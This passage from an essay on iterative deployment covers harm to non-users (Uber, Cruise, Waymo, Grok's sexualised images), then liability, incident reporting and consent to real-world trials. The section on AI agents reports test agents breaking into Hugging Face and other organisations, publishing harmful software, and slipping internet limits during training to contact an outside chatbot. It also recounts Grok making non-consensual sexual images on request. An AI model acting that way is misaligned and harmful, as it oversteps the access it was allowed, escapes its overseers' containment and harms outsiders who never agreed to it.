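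The example has to give equal weight to deaths the system causes and deaths it would have prevented. Suppose its numbers are lives, so a good system saves ten people in each period and a bad one kills 60. Rollback cannot revive anyone, but it prevents further deaths, so the figures in the first column of the table apply. On average, immediate release saves 12 lives and waiting saves nine. The irreversibility of death is no reason to wait here, because the deaths that the system would have prevented are irreversible too.

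Waiting has the advantage when the damage continues after rollback, as with the poisoned river or a published recipe for a weapon, but a large enough benefit can still favor immediate release. In the two-period example with persistent harm, immediate release becomes the best choice if the benefit of a good system rises from 10 to more than about 13.3 per period. If the harm and benefits continue for ten periods after the first, the benefit would have to exceed about 73. The objection about delay is therefore strongest for systems that do a lot of good and whose damage stops when they are withdrawn. Medicine has long had to weigh the lives lost while waiting for evidence against the lives saved by having it.

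A delay can be useful for more than learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that it gives people time to change laws and develop protection, so a technology that would have been harmful this year may be safe in a few years. But if nobody studies the system or prepares for it during the delay, people learn nothing and both the benefits and the harm are only postponed.

Acemoglu and Lensman propose that regulators let sectors where the technology could do little damage adopt it freely, and make those where it could do the most wait until the risk of disaster has fallen. A model might then help to draft hospital letters for years before it sets patients' drug doses. This delays fewer of the technology's benefits, but regulators have to know where the greatest dangers are.

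Average figures also don't show who bears the harm. If a system saves 70 people and kills 60 others, fewer people die overall, but the 60 may be people who never used it and would have been safe without it.

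## Harm to people who are not users

An outsider is a person harmed by a system they neither use nor bought, such as a pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi or a woman whose photograph a stranger uses a chatbot to turn into a fake nude. Harm to outsiders tests the fourth premise of iterative deployment, that whoever can correct the system has a reason to do so.

Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an external cost. Suppose a release brings its developer and users benefits worth 10 and does them harm worth 4. They gain 6 overall, so the release looks worthwhile to them. If it also does outsiders harm worth 9, the overall result is a loss of 3, but the people who decide on the release don't bear any of the harm to outsiders.

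The same thing happens with corrections. Suppose a fix would cost the developer 5 and would save 2 for the developer and its users and 7 for outsiders. The fix is worth 9 in total, but the developer loses 3 by making it. If the law made the developer pay for more than about 43% of the outsiders' harm, the fix would save it money. If only one victim in three gets compensation, the developer still saves money by not fixing the fault.

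People who are not users have no account to cancel and often no way to report the harm. Many don't know which company ran the system. A developer's user numbers and satisfaction scores can rise while harm to these people also increases.

### Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

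Uber had also programmed the car to delay emergency braking by one second because it was worried about false alarms. False alarms affected Uber directly, since they jolt the people inside the car and interrupt the test, while braking too late mostly harms whoever is in front of the car. If a company tunes its software by the errors its own staff notice, its cars will therefore tend to brake too little, even if nobody there is callous.

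The NTSB named the employee's inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the employee later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

Uber did face consequences. Arizona suspended its tests, and the company sold its self-driving division in 2020. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) write in *Rise of the machines* that this crash and one involving Cruise, another developer, were enough to damage public confidence and shut down self-driving programmes. Such publicity gives a company a strong reason to avoid a widely reported death, but much less reason to correct faults that injure people one at a time without making the news.

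### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). A human driving the taxi might not have avoided hitting her either, but the taxi pulled over because of a fault in Cruise's software, which had mistaken the crash for a side impact.

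Cruise corrected that fault in all 950 of its cars within weeks. But California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving cars, said that Cruise had at first shown it video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise found that more than 100 employees had known of the dragging before the company met officials the next day. The firm also found that staff had tried to play the full video, in some meetings over a bad connection, but had not pointed out what it showed.

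The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. In 2024 the company agreed to pay the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports, and to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. The two penalties total about $2,100 per car. Losing the permits cost far more, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. The prospect of that loss gave Cruise a good reason to repair its software, but also a reason to hope officials would not ask about the last part of the video.

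Outsiders could not have spotted a problem at Cruise from its crash record, because the company did not publish its mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough that an ordinary driver might have told the police, compared with 18% for Waymo, its main competitor. Cruise's higher share could mean that its crashes were more serious, or only that it had fewer minor ones to report.

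### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, provides the best case for iterative deployment among people who are not users. It opened its driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded one city at a time. Several groups have compared its crashes with those of human drivers, and all the comparisons favour Waymo, though by different amounts. The company supplied at least some of the data for most of them.

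The most independent comparison comes from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American motor insurers fund. Their study, a preprint, uses Waymo's own mileage figures and covers about 50 million driverless miles on ordinary streets from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report far smaller crashes than human drivers do, so the researchers read every crash report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo in driverless operation, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same cities was 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's was 68% lower.

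The result varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and its rate in Austin was slightly higher than human drivers', though on very few miles. For pedestrians and cyclists, there were too few crashes to tell whether Waymo was safer. Waymo hit one pedestrian where human drivers would have hit about four, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 97% fewer such crashes to 69% more. It had three crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had two or three.

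Waymo's own figures cover many more miles. Its safety web page compares 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with police records of human driving. Waymo counts seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, where it would expect 93 from human drivers, and nine that injured a cyclist, where it would expect 65. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers. Waymo's summary of the latest paper, which covers 56.7 million miles, reports similar reductions of 92% for pedestrians and 82% for cyclists.

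These percentages depend heavily on how many crashes human drivers would be expected to have. Waymo raises the human figures because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, it would expect about 63 injured-pedestrian crashes instead of 93, and its actual seven would still be 89% fewer. Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. This weighting is reasonable but makes a large difference. At the human rates in Teoh and colleagues' study, which apply to whole urban areas, 271.3 million miles would produce about 23 crashes with pedestrians and 14 with cyclists, though this is only a rough check because the definitions differ. Waymo's seven pedestrian crashes look much better than human driving by either standard, but its nine cyclist crashes do so only by Waymo's own.

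People hit by a company's cars make their own insurance claims, so the claims provide a check that doesn't rely on the company's description of its crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless taxis, cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles and reports that it found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The insurer Swiss Re worked on the study with Waymo.

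A cautious automated car might also cause crashes by braking so suddenly that the driver behind runs into it. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked at rear-end crashes that involved an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. Human drivers strike and are struck equally often, but the automated cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. This could reflect good driving or too much sudden braking. Teoh and colleagues' figures favour good driving, since other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than into human-driven ones, though the margin of error just includes no difference.

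About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty, so they had no passengers to injure. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash causes injury. They affect the comparison less for pedestrians and cyclists, because an empty car can hurt them just as badly as an occupied one.

Waymo also compares individual crashes with what a human driver would have done. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The company said that the car had braked to below 6 miles an hour and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The estimate for the human driver may well be right, but it comes from Waymo's own model of a hypothetical driver. Two federal agencies have opened investigations.

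### Recalls and repeated faults

Low crash rates can hide specific faults, and some of Waymo's have returned after the company corrected them. In late 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars to update software that had let them drive past school buses stopped to let children on or off. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency said that most of the incidents had happened after the update.

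Schoolchildren in Austin were not Waymo's users, but they had a school district to act on their behalf. Cameras on the district's buses recorded Waymo cars passing them illegally, and the district asked Waymo to keep its cars away during the hours when children were getting on and off. Waymo declined. It had reason to improve its software, since passing a school bus looks terrible, but it would have borne the whole cost of stopping for several hours a day, and the benefit would have gone to the children.

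Driverless cars have also affected road workers. In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. The company stopped using freeways, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and later returned to them. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on a freeway (dates from The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It noted that the new incidents followed corrective action for the earlier ones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

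Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in other states too, and filed two more recalls on 19 November. These cover all 4,488 of its driverless cars (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo had no remedy ready when it announced that recall. The other concerns police directing traffic by hand, and follows a collision. Waymo said the freeway incidents had caused no collisions or injuries (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

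Iterative deployment can fairly be said to have worked as intended in the first round, because Waymo and the regulators found the faults before anyone died of them. But when a fault comes back after a recall, the developer has learned from the first release stage that something is wrong but not how to fix it, and the same people stay exposed during each attempt. These faults don't show up much in the crash statistics, which leave out a car that drives through a construction site and happens to miss everyone. The statistics on pedestrians and cyclists also cover only ordinary streets.

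### Sexual images of real people

Car crashes are usually accidents, but a chatbot that makes sexual images of someone without their consent harms that person by doing what the user asked. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot Grok to alter photographs of women to show them in underwear, bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted many of the results publicly, often in reply to the woman's own post. xAI, the company that built Grok, also owned X.

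The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The estimate included images of people in swimwear, and the group did not establish how many images showed real people who had not consented, so the number of victims is uncertain, though plainly very large.

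On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok image requests on the network to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make sexualised images of real people, but the company was now selling the ability to do so. On 14 January X said it would stop all users from using Grok to put real people into revealing clothing. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards could still get sexualised images from it, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented. Neither restriction could remove the images that people had already saved.

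By then several authorities had acted. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. Ofcom, the British regulator of online services, opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. The order of events doesn't prove that government pressure led to the stricter rule, but about two weeks of complaints from the women themselves had not.

xAI could see the harm from the beginning, because Grok ran on the company's own servers and many of its images appeared on the company's own network. The January restrictions showed that xAI could also reduce the harm. Ignorance and technical difficulty therefore explain little of the delay, which makes the case unusually clear evidence against the fourth premise. The misuse was also foreseeable, because "undressing" apps had existed for years. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a centre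 for free speech research at Columbia University, notes that car makers must allow for failures that arise from "ordinary abuse" of a car, even abuse that the contract forbids. By that standard, a rule in the terms of service against sexual images would not have been enough.

### AI agents that reached outside organisations

Developers usually present more testing as the safe alternative to release. In 2026 several tests of AI agents harmed outsiders themselves.

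In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their cyber abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report says the company found only four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably been responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated.

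Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the tests went back to April, so the public learned of the earliest test at least three months after it took place. One model had published harmful software that ran on 15 systems.

Training also exposed outsiders to risk. The Press Trust of India reported in September that an OpenAI agent had bypassed limits on its internet access during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press reported that agents had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI stopped the affected run and paused other work with its most capable models.

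These companies had strong reasons to fix the problem, if only because the incidents embarrassed them and invited investigation, but they were poorly placed to notice it. A developer's monitoring covers its own test, so an agent that leaves the test also leaves most of the monitoring. The affected organisation sees an intrusion but cannot tell that it came from a laboratory, so it does not know whom to call. A developer can reduce the delay in detection by marking its agents' traffic and watching what leaves its network. A model can also be considered unreleased, with no users at all, while people elsewhere are already dealing with its effects.

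### When outsiders gain

The strongest reply to these concerns is that deployment can also benefit people who are not users. Developers leave these benefits out of their calculations, just as they leave out harms to outsiders. If automated cars hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, they make people who never ride in one safer, and a regulator who delays the cars leaves those people at greater risk. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state road safety offices, complained that people expect automated cars "to be flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" that kills tens of thousands a year (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*).

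For Waymo, I think this reply largely succeeds on the question of net benefit, at least on ordinary streets in the cities studied, provided the taxis replace human driving instead of adding to it. Crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, although the rate per mile was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The total matters to pedestrians because any of the cars might hit them. At the rates in Teoh and colleagues' study, driverless taxis could cover about three miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before the total number of crashes rose. That is a wide margin, but taxis use some of it when they drive empty between passengers.

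The reply does not apply to Grok, since a woman in a faked picture gets nothing in return. It is also weak for the test incidents, because although Hugging Face may have learned about gaps in its defences, it could have hired someone to look for them.

Even a clear net benefit does not settle who may impose the risk. The evidence for Waymo's safety came after years of driving, so people on the streets of Phoenix in 2020 had to take it largely on trust. Uber also promised safer roads. At release, good and bad developers both offer outsiders a forecast, so a developer's later success cannot be what entitled it to begin.

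Defenders can answer that every new driver also imposes a risk on strangers without asking them, and it would be odd to require Waymo to get every pedestrian's agreement. But a new driver has to pass a test set by a public authority, carry insurance and obey the police, and can lose the licence. Most adults who face risks from other people's driving also drive, so they impose similar risks in return. A child at a bus stop imposes no such risk on a taxi company that profits from the streets of a whole city. The company therefore needs permission from someone who answers to the people exposed, which raises the question of collective consent. A good safety record doesn't replace that permission, though it is a reason for the authority to grant it.

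### Liability and insurance

Liability makes the developer pay for harm to outsiders, which gives it a reason to prevent that harm. In the opening example, a developer that had to pay the full 9 would face a loss of 3 and would not release the system. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, explain that American courts can find a company negligent even if it did what everyone else in its industry did. They cite a 1932 decision against the owner of a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. On this reasoning, an AI company could not defend itself by showing that its competitors also released systems without a cheap safeguard.

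Liability works fairly well for road accidents because the injured person usually knows which car hit them, the harm is physical, and the police write a report. It works badly when many people each suffer a small loss. If 10,000 people each suffer harm worth $2,000 and a lawsuit costs $20,000, nobody sues, and the developer pays nothing for $20 million of harm. The women whose pictures Grok altered faced a further problem because both the company and an anonymous user contributed to the harm. Under nuclear law, an operator that fails to keep its plant secure remains liable for harm that third parties cause, and Kierans and colleagues want AI companies to be liable for misuse on similar grounds.

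A US statute of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available to it. Victims get paid quickly, but the cap doesn't limit the harm. With a cap of 3 in the opening example, the developer would still gain 3 after paying compensation, so it would release the system and leave outsiders with uncompensated losses of 6 out of 9. Bankruptcy has the same effect because it also limits what a developer pays.

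The European Union dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. Its revised law on defective products covers software, but only applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, so it does not cover anything described here.

Insurance can turn liability into a reason to be careful before anyone is hurt. An insurer that knows little about a fleet can combine the fleet's own record with a general benchmark, giving the record more weight as evidence builds up. Suppose a fleet has had one claim per million miles in its old city and the benchmark is ten. If the insurer gives the old record a weight of 30% in a new city, it will price for 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.3 claims per million miles. The operator pays more when it enters unfamiliar conditions and less as it builds a good record there, which suits a staged release. But the insurer only charges for harm that somebody can claim for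 under liability law, so the premium gives the operator no reason to prevent other harm.

### Incident reports and permits

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Without those reports, nobody outside Waymo could have checked its record. But the companies write the crash descriptions themselves. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the descriptions contained redactions and that some were entirely blacked out. Jang used a language model to sort the crashes by type and found that the descriptions often omitted injuries, airbag deployments and police involvement recorded in other data fields. The wording also led the model to misidentify who had hit whom. In 26 crashes the damage indicated that the automated car had hit the other party, but the model classified only seven that way after processing the company's description.

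Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its mileage by month and place, and want NHTSA to forbid complete redactions. Both changes would cost little. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so the public knows most about the company with the best record and cannot calculate a crash rate for the others (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). A reporting system should also accept reports from outsiders, because the Austin school district and Hugging Face both had evidence that the developer lacked or had not acted on.

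An authority can suspend a permit without a victim, a lawsuit or a proven cause. California barred Waymo from freeways six days after the incident in the construction zone, although nobody was hurt, and required the company to show that it had solved the problem. The authority can also limit the restriction to the activity at fault. Waymo kept its service on ordinary streets, where its record is good, while Cruise lost its permits both to carry the public and to test without a driver, according to California State Assembly records. New state rules from 2026 let police cite a company for its cars' traffic offences, and require it to answer emergency services within 30 seconds and to direct its cars away from an incident within two minutes of a request (California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). A company that ignores such a request may have its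 permit restricted or suspended, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

Suspension always comes after the first incident, and it depends on the authority learning what happened, as the Cruise case showed. Liu and colleagues propose an independent test before large-scale release, and say no systematic version exists yet. One part resembles a driving test, with set situations such as another car cutting in. The other puts the software into simulated traffic where dangerous events are far more common than on real roads, then adjusts the results for the difference. If the simulation makes a hazard 100 times as common, each resulting crash counts as a hundredth of one. Testers can then estimate a rare crash rate without driving billions of miles, provided the simulated road users behave like real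 ones.

No authority issued a permit for Grok's image editing or for the tests that reached Hugging Face. Requiring a permit for each of the thousands of uses of general-purpose AI would be unworkable. A narrower rule could cover functions that act on people who are not there to object, such as altering photographs of real people or running agents with access to the open internet. The Knight essay argues against leaving such decisions to the companies, because they lack independence and their internal routines can filter out the information about risk that a regulator wants. It recommends that companies involve outside groups when deciding where and how to reduce a risk. For image editing, that would mean consulting organisations that support victims of sexual abuse before the feature goes live, when their objections could still change it.

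## Consent to being part of a trial

The fifth premise of iterative deployment is that the people exposed to a release have agreed to it or could refuse. Consulting them beforehand gives them a chance to object, but it doesn't mean they agree. Companies, police forces and governments often rely on something that resembles agreement, so anyone testing the premise must first define agreement.

### Valid consent and its substitutes

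Philosophers have developed their accounts of consent mainly for medicine. A person's consent is valid if she has the relevant information, understands it, has the capacity to decide and is free to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that a doctor who does something substantial to a competent adult's body without such consent normally wrongs her, even if the treatment would have helped. Consent also covers only a particular act under a particular description, so someone who agrees to a filling has not agreed to help test a new anaesthetic.

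People can be told what a trial involves without understanding it. Many people who join a clinical trial believe its purpose is to treat them, even after researchers have told them plainly that it is to gain knowledge and that they may get a placebo. Listing every serious risk can make the misunderstanding worse, because it makes the consent form too long for most people to absorb.

Freedom to refuse is harder to judge. A threat plainly removes it. But if a poor man can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial, some philosophers think his consent is involuntary because he has no decent alternative. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a rich patient whose only hope is a very unpleasant drug. She has no decent alternative either, yet nobody thinks her doctor should withhold it. One way to separate consent from submission is to ask whether the person making the offer has unfairly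 limited the other person's choices.

Accepting terms of service rarely meets these standards. For a week in 2012, Facebook showed some of 689,003 users fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones, to see whether the mood of their own posts changed. The researchers wrote that the users had given informed consent by accepting the site's data policy, but the users did not know about the experiment and so could not refuse to take part.

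*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) discusses consent to the use of personal data, but its analysis also applies to consent to being part of a trial. Consent normally has a specific purpose, a clear scope, identifiable parties, a time limit and a real way to withdraw. A chatbot's terms cover almost any purpose and every later version, so a user who accepted them in 2023 has supposedly agreed to models that did not yet exist. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) also concludes that such broad agreements cannot create real consent. It adds that even informed consent does not amount to agency, which is the ability to influence what happens after agreeing.

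Notice is an even weaker basis for consent. When police put up a sign saying that facial recognition cameras are scanning faces, passers-by who walk on have arguably accepted the scan if they had another convenient route. If the cameras cover the only entrance to the station, the sign informs people but gives them no practical choice.

Approval by an elected body gives a release public authority, and the body can attach conditions or later withdraw its approval. But a resident who opposed the decision has not consented to it. She has to live with it, as she does with a tax she voted against. A fair society may owe her no more than this process, but the release then has to be justified by something other than her consent.

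### The argument that new technology is an experiment

In 1983 Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger argued in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering* that engineering is a form of social experimentation and should require informed consent. Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer made a similar case in 1994 about "real-world experiments" whose risks nobody can predict. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Van de Poel, 2015) builds on both.

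1. Nobody can fully predict what a technology will do to people until there is experience of its use.
2. Laboratory tests and forecasts reduce the uncertainty but do not remove it, so people discover some effects only by putting the technology into use.
3. Finding out what something does to people by doing it to them is an experiment on them.
4. An experiment on people is acceptable only if it meets the conditions of research ethics.
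5. Introducing a new technology is therefore acceptable only if it meets those conditions, adapted where necessary.

The first two steps apply only where people have little experience with a technology. A new bridge of a familiar design is not an experiment in van de Poel's sense. Nuclear power has been in use for more than fifty years and is no longer experimental in some respects, but storing its waste for 10,000 years still is. The newest version of a chatbot may be experimental even if the chatbot is a familiar product.

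Critics can fairly object to the third step, because a scientist's experiment has a question, a method and usually a comparison group, and most product launches have none of these. Van de Poel concedes that there may be no identifiable experimenter. He calls the introduction of a technology a "de facto" experiment, which he thinks society should make deliberate and responsible. The objection is weaker against iterative deployment than against ordinary sales, because a developer that gives learning as a reason for a release can hardly deny that it is experimenting.

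The fourth step could have a perverse effect if it applied only to people who measure results. A company that gave everyone an untested feature and recorded nothing would face no ethics committee, while one that carefully compared two versions would. Michelle Meyer and colleagues found a similar bias in public opinion in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019). People often disapproved of a randomised comparison of two policies even when they had no objection to imposing either one on everyone. Van de Poel's conditions avoid this problem because they apply to any experimental technology, and a failure to monitor the results counts against the release.

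Defenders of iterative deployment would recognise the earlier work behind his argument. In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma of control: while a technology is new enough to change easily, nobody knows its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, society may depend on it too much to change it. Karl Popper and Charles Lindblom had already recommended taking small steps and learning from error. Van de Poel accepts that method and asks what the people in the experiment are owed.

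### Why individual consent fits badly

Van de Poel accepts the comparison with research but rejects individual consent as the test, for three reasons. The first is that a developer may be unable to identify everyone a technology will affect, let alone ask them. For example, a driverless taxi company could not identify everyone who might cross the road in front of its cars in the next year.

Second, requiring individual consent would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to others. If each of 100,000 residents independently had a 99.99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agreed would be about one in 22,000. In medicine a refusal usually affects only the person who refuses, but a power station affects its neighbours whether or not they consent.

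Van de Poel's third reason is that the risks may be unknown, so the information that a rational person would want does not exist. This is less convincing. The Stanford encyclopedia reports a common view that people can validly consent despite unknown side effects if the effects are unknown only because the research is at an early stage. Someone can knowingly accept an uncertain risk, provided that the developer admits the uncertainty. The third reason does rule out a developer claiming that users accepted a danger neither side had thought of.

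Martin and Schinzinger had tried to solve the first problem with proxies. The developer would publish the information in an understandable form, and a group representing people with similar interests and exposure would consent for them. Van de Poel asks whether the group would have to be unanimous. If so, any one member could again veto the trial. If a majority is enough, the outvoted members have not consented, and the procedure is a kind of collective approval.

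Asveld (2006) argues in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* that patients seldom question whether curing disease is worthwhile, so a doctor mostly has to explain the risks of a particular treatment, whereas people often dispute the aim of a technology. Opponents of 3G phone masts, for example, argued that the existing masts were good enough for calls and messages and that the new ones provided only luxuries. Asveld concludes that people should have a say earlier and on more questions than patients do, including whether the technology is needed, but that each person should have less power over the outcome than a patient has.

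### Van de Poel's conditions, applied to Waymo

Van de Poel proposes 16 conditions in place of individual consent. He derives them from the main principles of medical ethics and from three codes for research on people.

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. 2. Monitoring that respects privacy. 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop. 4. Containment of risks as far as reasonable. 5. Deliberate scaling up, to limit harm and improve learning. 6. A flexible set-up that avoids lock-in. 7. No weakening of society's resilience. |
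| Doing good | 8. A reasonable expectation of social benefit. 9. Clear responsibilities. |
| Respect for autonomy | 10. Informed subjects. 11. Approval by democratically legitimised bodies. 12. Subjects' influence over how the experiment starts, runs and stops. 13. Subjects' ability to withdraw. |
| Justice | 14. Exclusion of vulnerable people, extra protection for them or a particular benefit to them. 15. A fair distribution of hazards and benefits. 16. Reversible harm or, failing that, compensation. |

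Waymo's driverless taxis do well on the first group. The company used simulation and human safety drivers before removing the drivers, publishes its mileage, and expanded one city at a time. A city could still do without the taxis, so lock-in is not yet a serious problem. Waymo has a mixed record of willingness to adapt, as its recalls and its refusal of the Austin school district's request showed. Its crash record on ordinary streets is good reason to expect a social benefit.

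The conditions on autonomy are harder to meet. People can see the cars, but that gives them only notice. State agencies in California issued the permits, but whether this satisfies condition 11 depends on which public should approve. San Francisco's officials objected to a large expansion of driverless taxis in 2023, and a state commission appointed by the governor allowed it anyway. Pedestrians have little formal influence over the service and can withdraw only by staying off the streets. The schoolchildren in Austin were a vulnerable group with no special benefit, so under condition 14 they needed extra protection, which their school district requested.

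Van de Poel calls his conditions prima facie obligations, meaning that a stronger moral reason can override any of them, and warns against using them as a checklist. A large fall in deaths might therefore justify Waymo's service although nobody can withdraw from it. The framework doesn't determine how large the fall has to be. It also shows that the usual safety argument is one-sided, because a developer can meet much of the first group of conditions by releasing in steps, watching closely and stopping when necessary, yet do nothing about conditions 10 to 15.

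### Research that proceeds without consent

Medicine allows some experiments on people who have not agreed to them. In the United States, 21 CFR 50.24 permits this in emergency research, such as a trial of a treatment for cardiac arrest. The exception applies only if the patient's life is in danger, the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and treatment has to begin before researchers can get consent from the patient or a representative. Taking part must also offer the patient a prospect of direct benefit, and the research must be impracticable without the exception.

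The researchers also have to consult the communities where the trial will take place, publish the plan and its risks beforehand, set up an independent committee to monitor the data, and publish the results. If there is time, they must try to reach a relative who could object. As soon as feasible afterwards, they have to tell the patient or family that they may end participation without penalty.

These substitutes for consent can be weak. In a trial of the blood substitute PolyHeme at American trauma centres, which ended in 2006, residents could opt out in advance by asking for a blue bracelet to wear, but people who had never heard of the trial were unlikely to ask for one. About 13% of the patients assigned to PolyHeme died within 30 days, compared with about 10% of those on standard care, a difference that chance could explain.

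The rule shows that consent is not always necessary, but it gives AI developers little help because it excuses researchers who cannot ask for consent. A company whose users are conscious and able to respond can ask them, and taking a month to do so would usually not cause any deaths. The exception would fit an AI system that guides treatment in an ambulance much better than it would fit a new chatbot.

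Trials that assign whole communities raise the problem of the veto again. If researchers assign villages to receive a vaccine or not, each villager can still refuse the injection. But from 1945, researchers added fluoride to the water in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and compared children's teeth there with those in another city, and nobody who drank the tap water could refuse. The *Ottawa Statement* (2012), guidelines for such trials, allows an ethics committee to waive consent when the research would otherwise be infeasible and the risk to participants is minimal. Permission from a mayor or a hospital's managers does not replace consent where consent is required. People cannot opt out of a driverless taxi service on their streets either, but a collision can do far more than minimal harm.

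From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested how persuasive AI is in real debate by deceiving people who had not consented to take part. They used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The accounts posed as people, among them a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers used a second model to guess the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so that the reply could exploit these details. Their instructions to the model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

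The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards and told its members in April 2025. The researchers defended it by saying that disclosure would have spoiled the test, that they had checked each comment for harm, and that society needed to know about the danger. The first point has some merit. According to the Stanford encyclopedia, deceptive studies are very common in psychology, and some ethicists accept certain forms of them. The usual conditions are low risk, a debriefing and the lack of another method.

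The defence fails because other methods were available. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the same forum's posts, without deceiving its members. Researchers can also pay volunteers to debate an opponent who may be a person or a machine. That would be less realistic, but the volunteers could refuse. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university reprimanded the lead researcher and the team decided not to publish, but members had already spent months confiding in strangers who did not exist.

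### Testing under the EU AI Act

Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act puts a version of these ideas into law. It lets developers test certain high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market, including systems for uses such as hiring, education, credit and access to public benefits. The developer needs a testing plan and the national authority's approval. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the test counts as approved unless national law provides otherwise. A test may last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by up to six more. The developer must protect vulnerable people appropriately and be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions and decisions.

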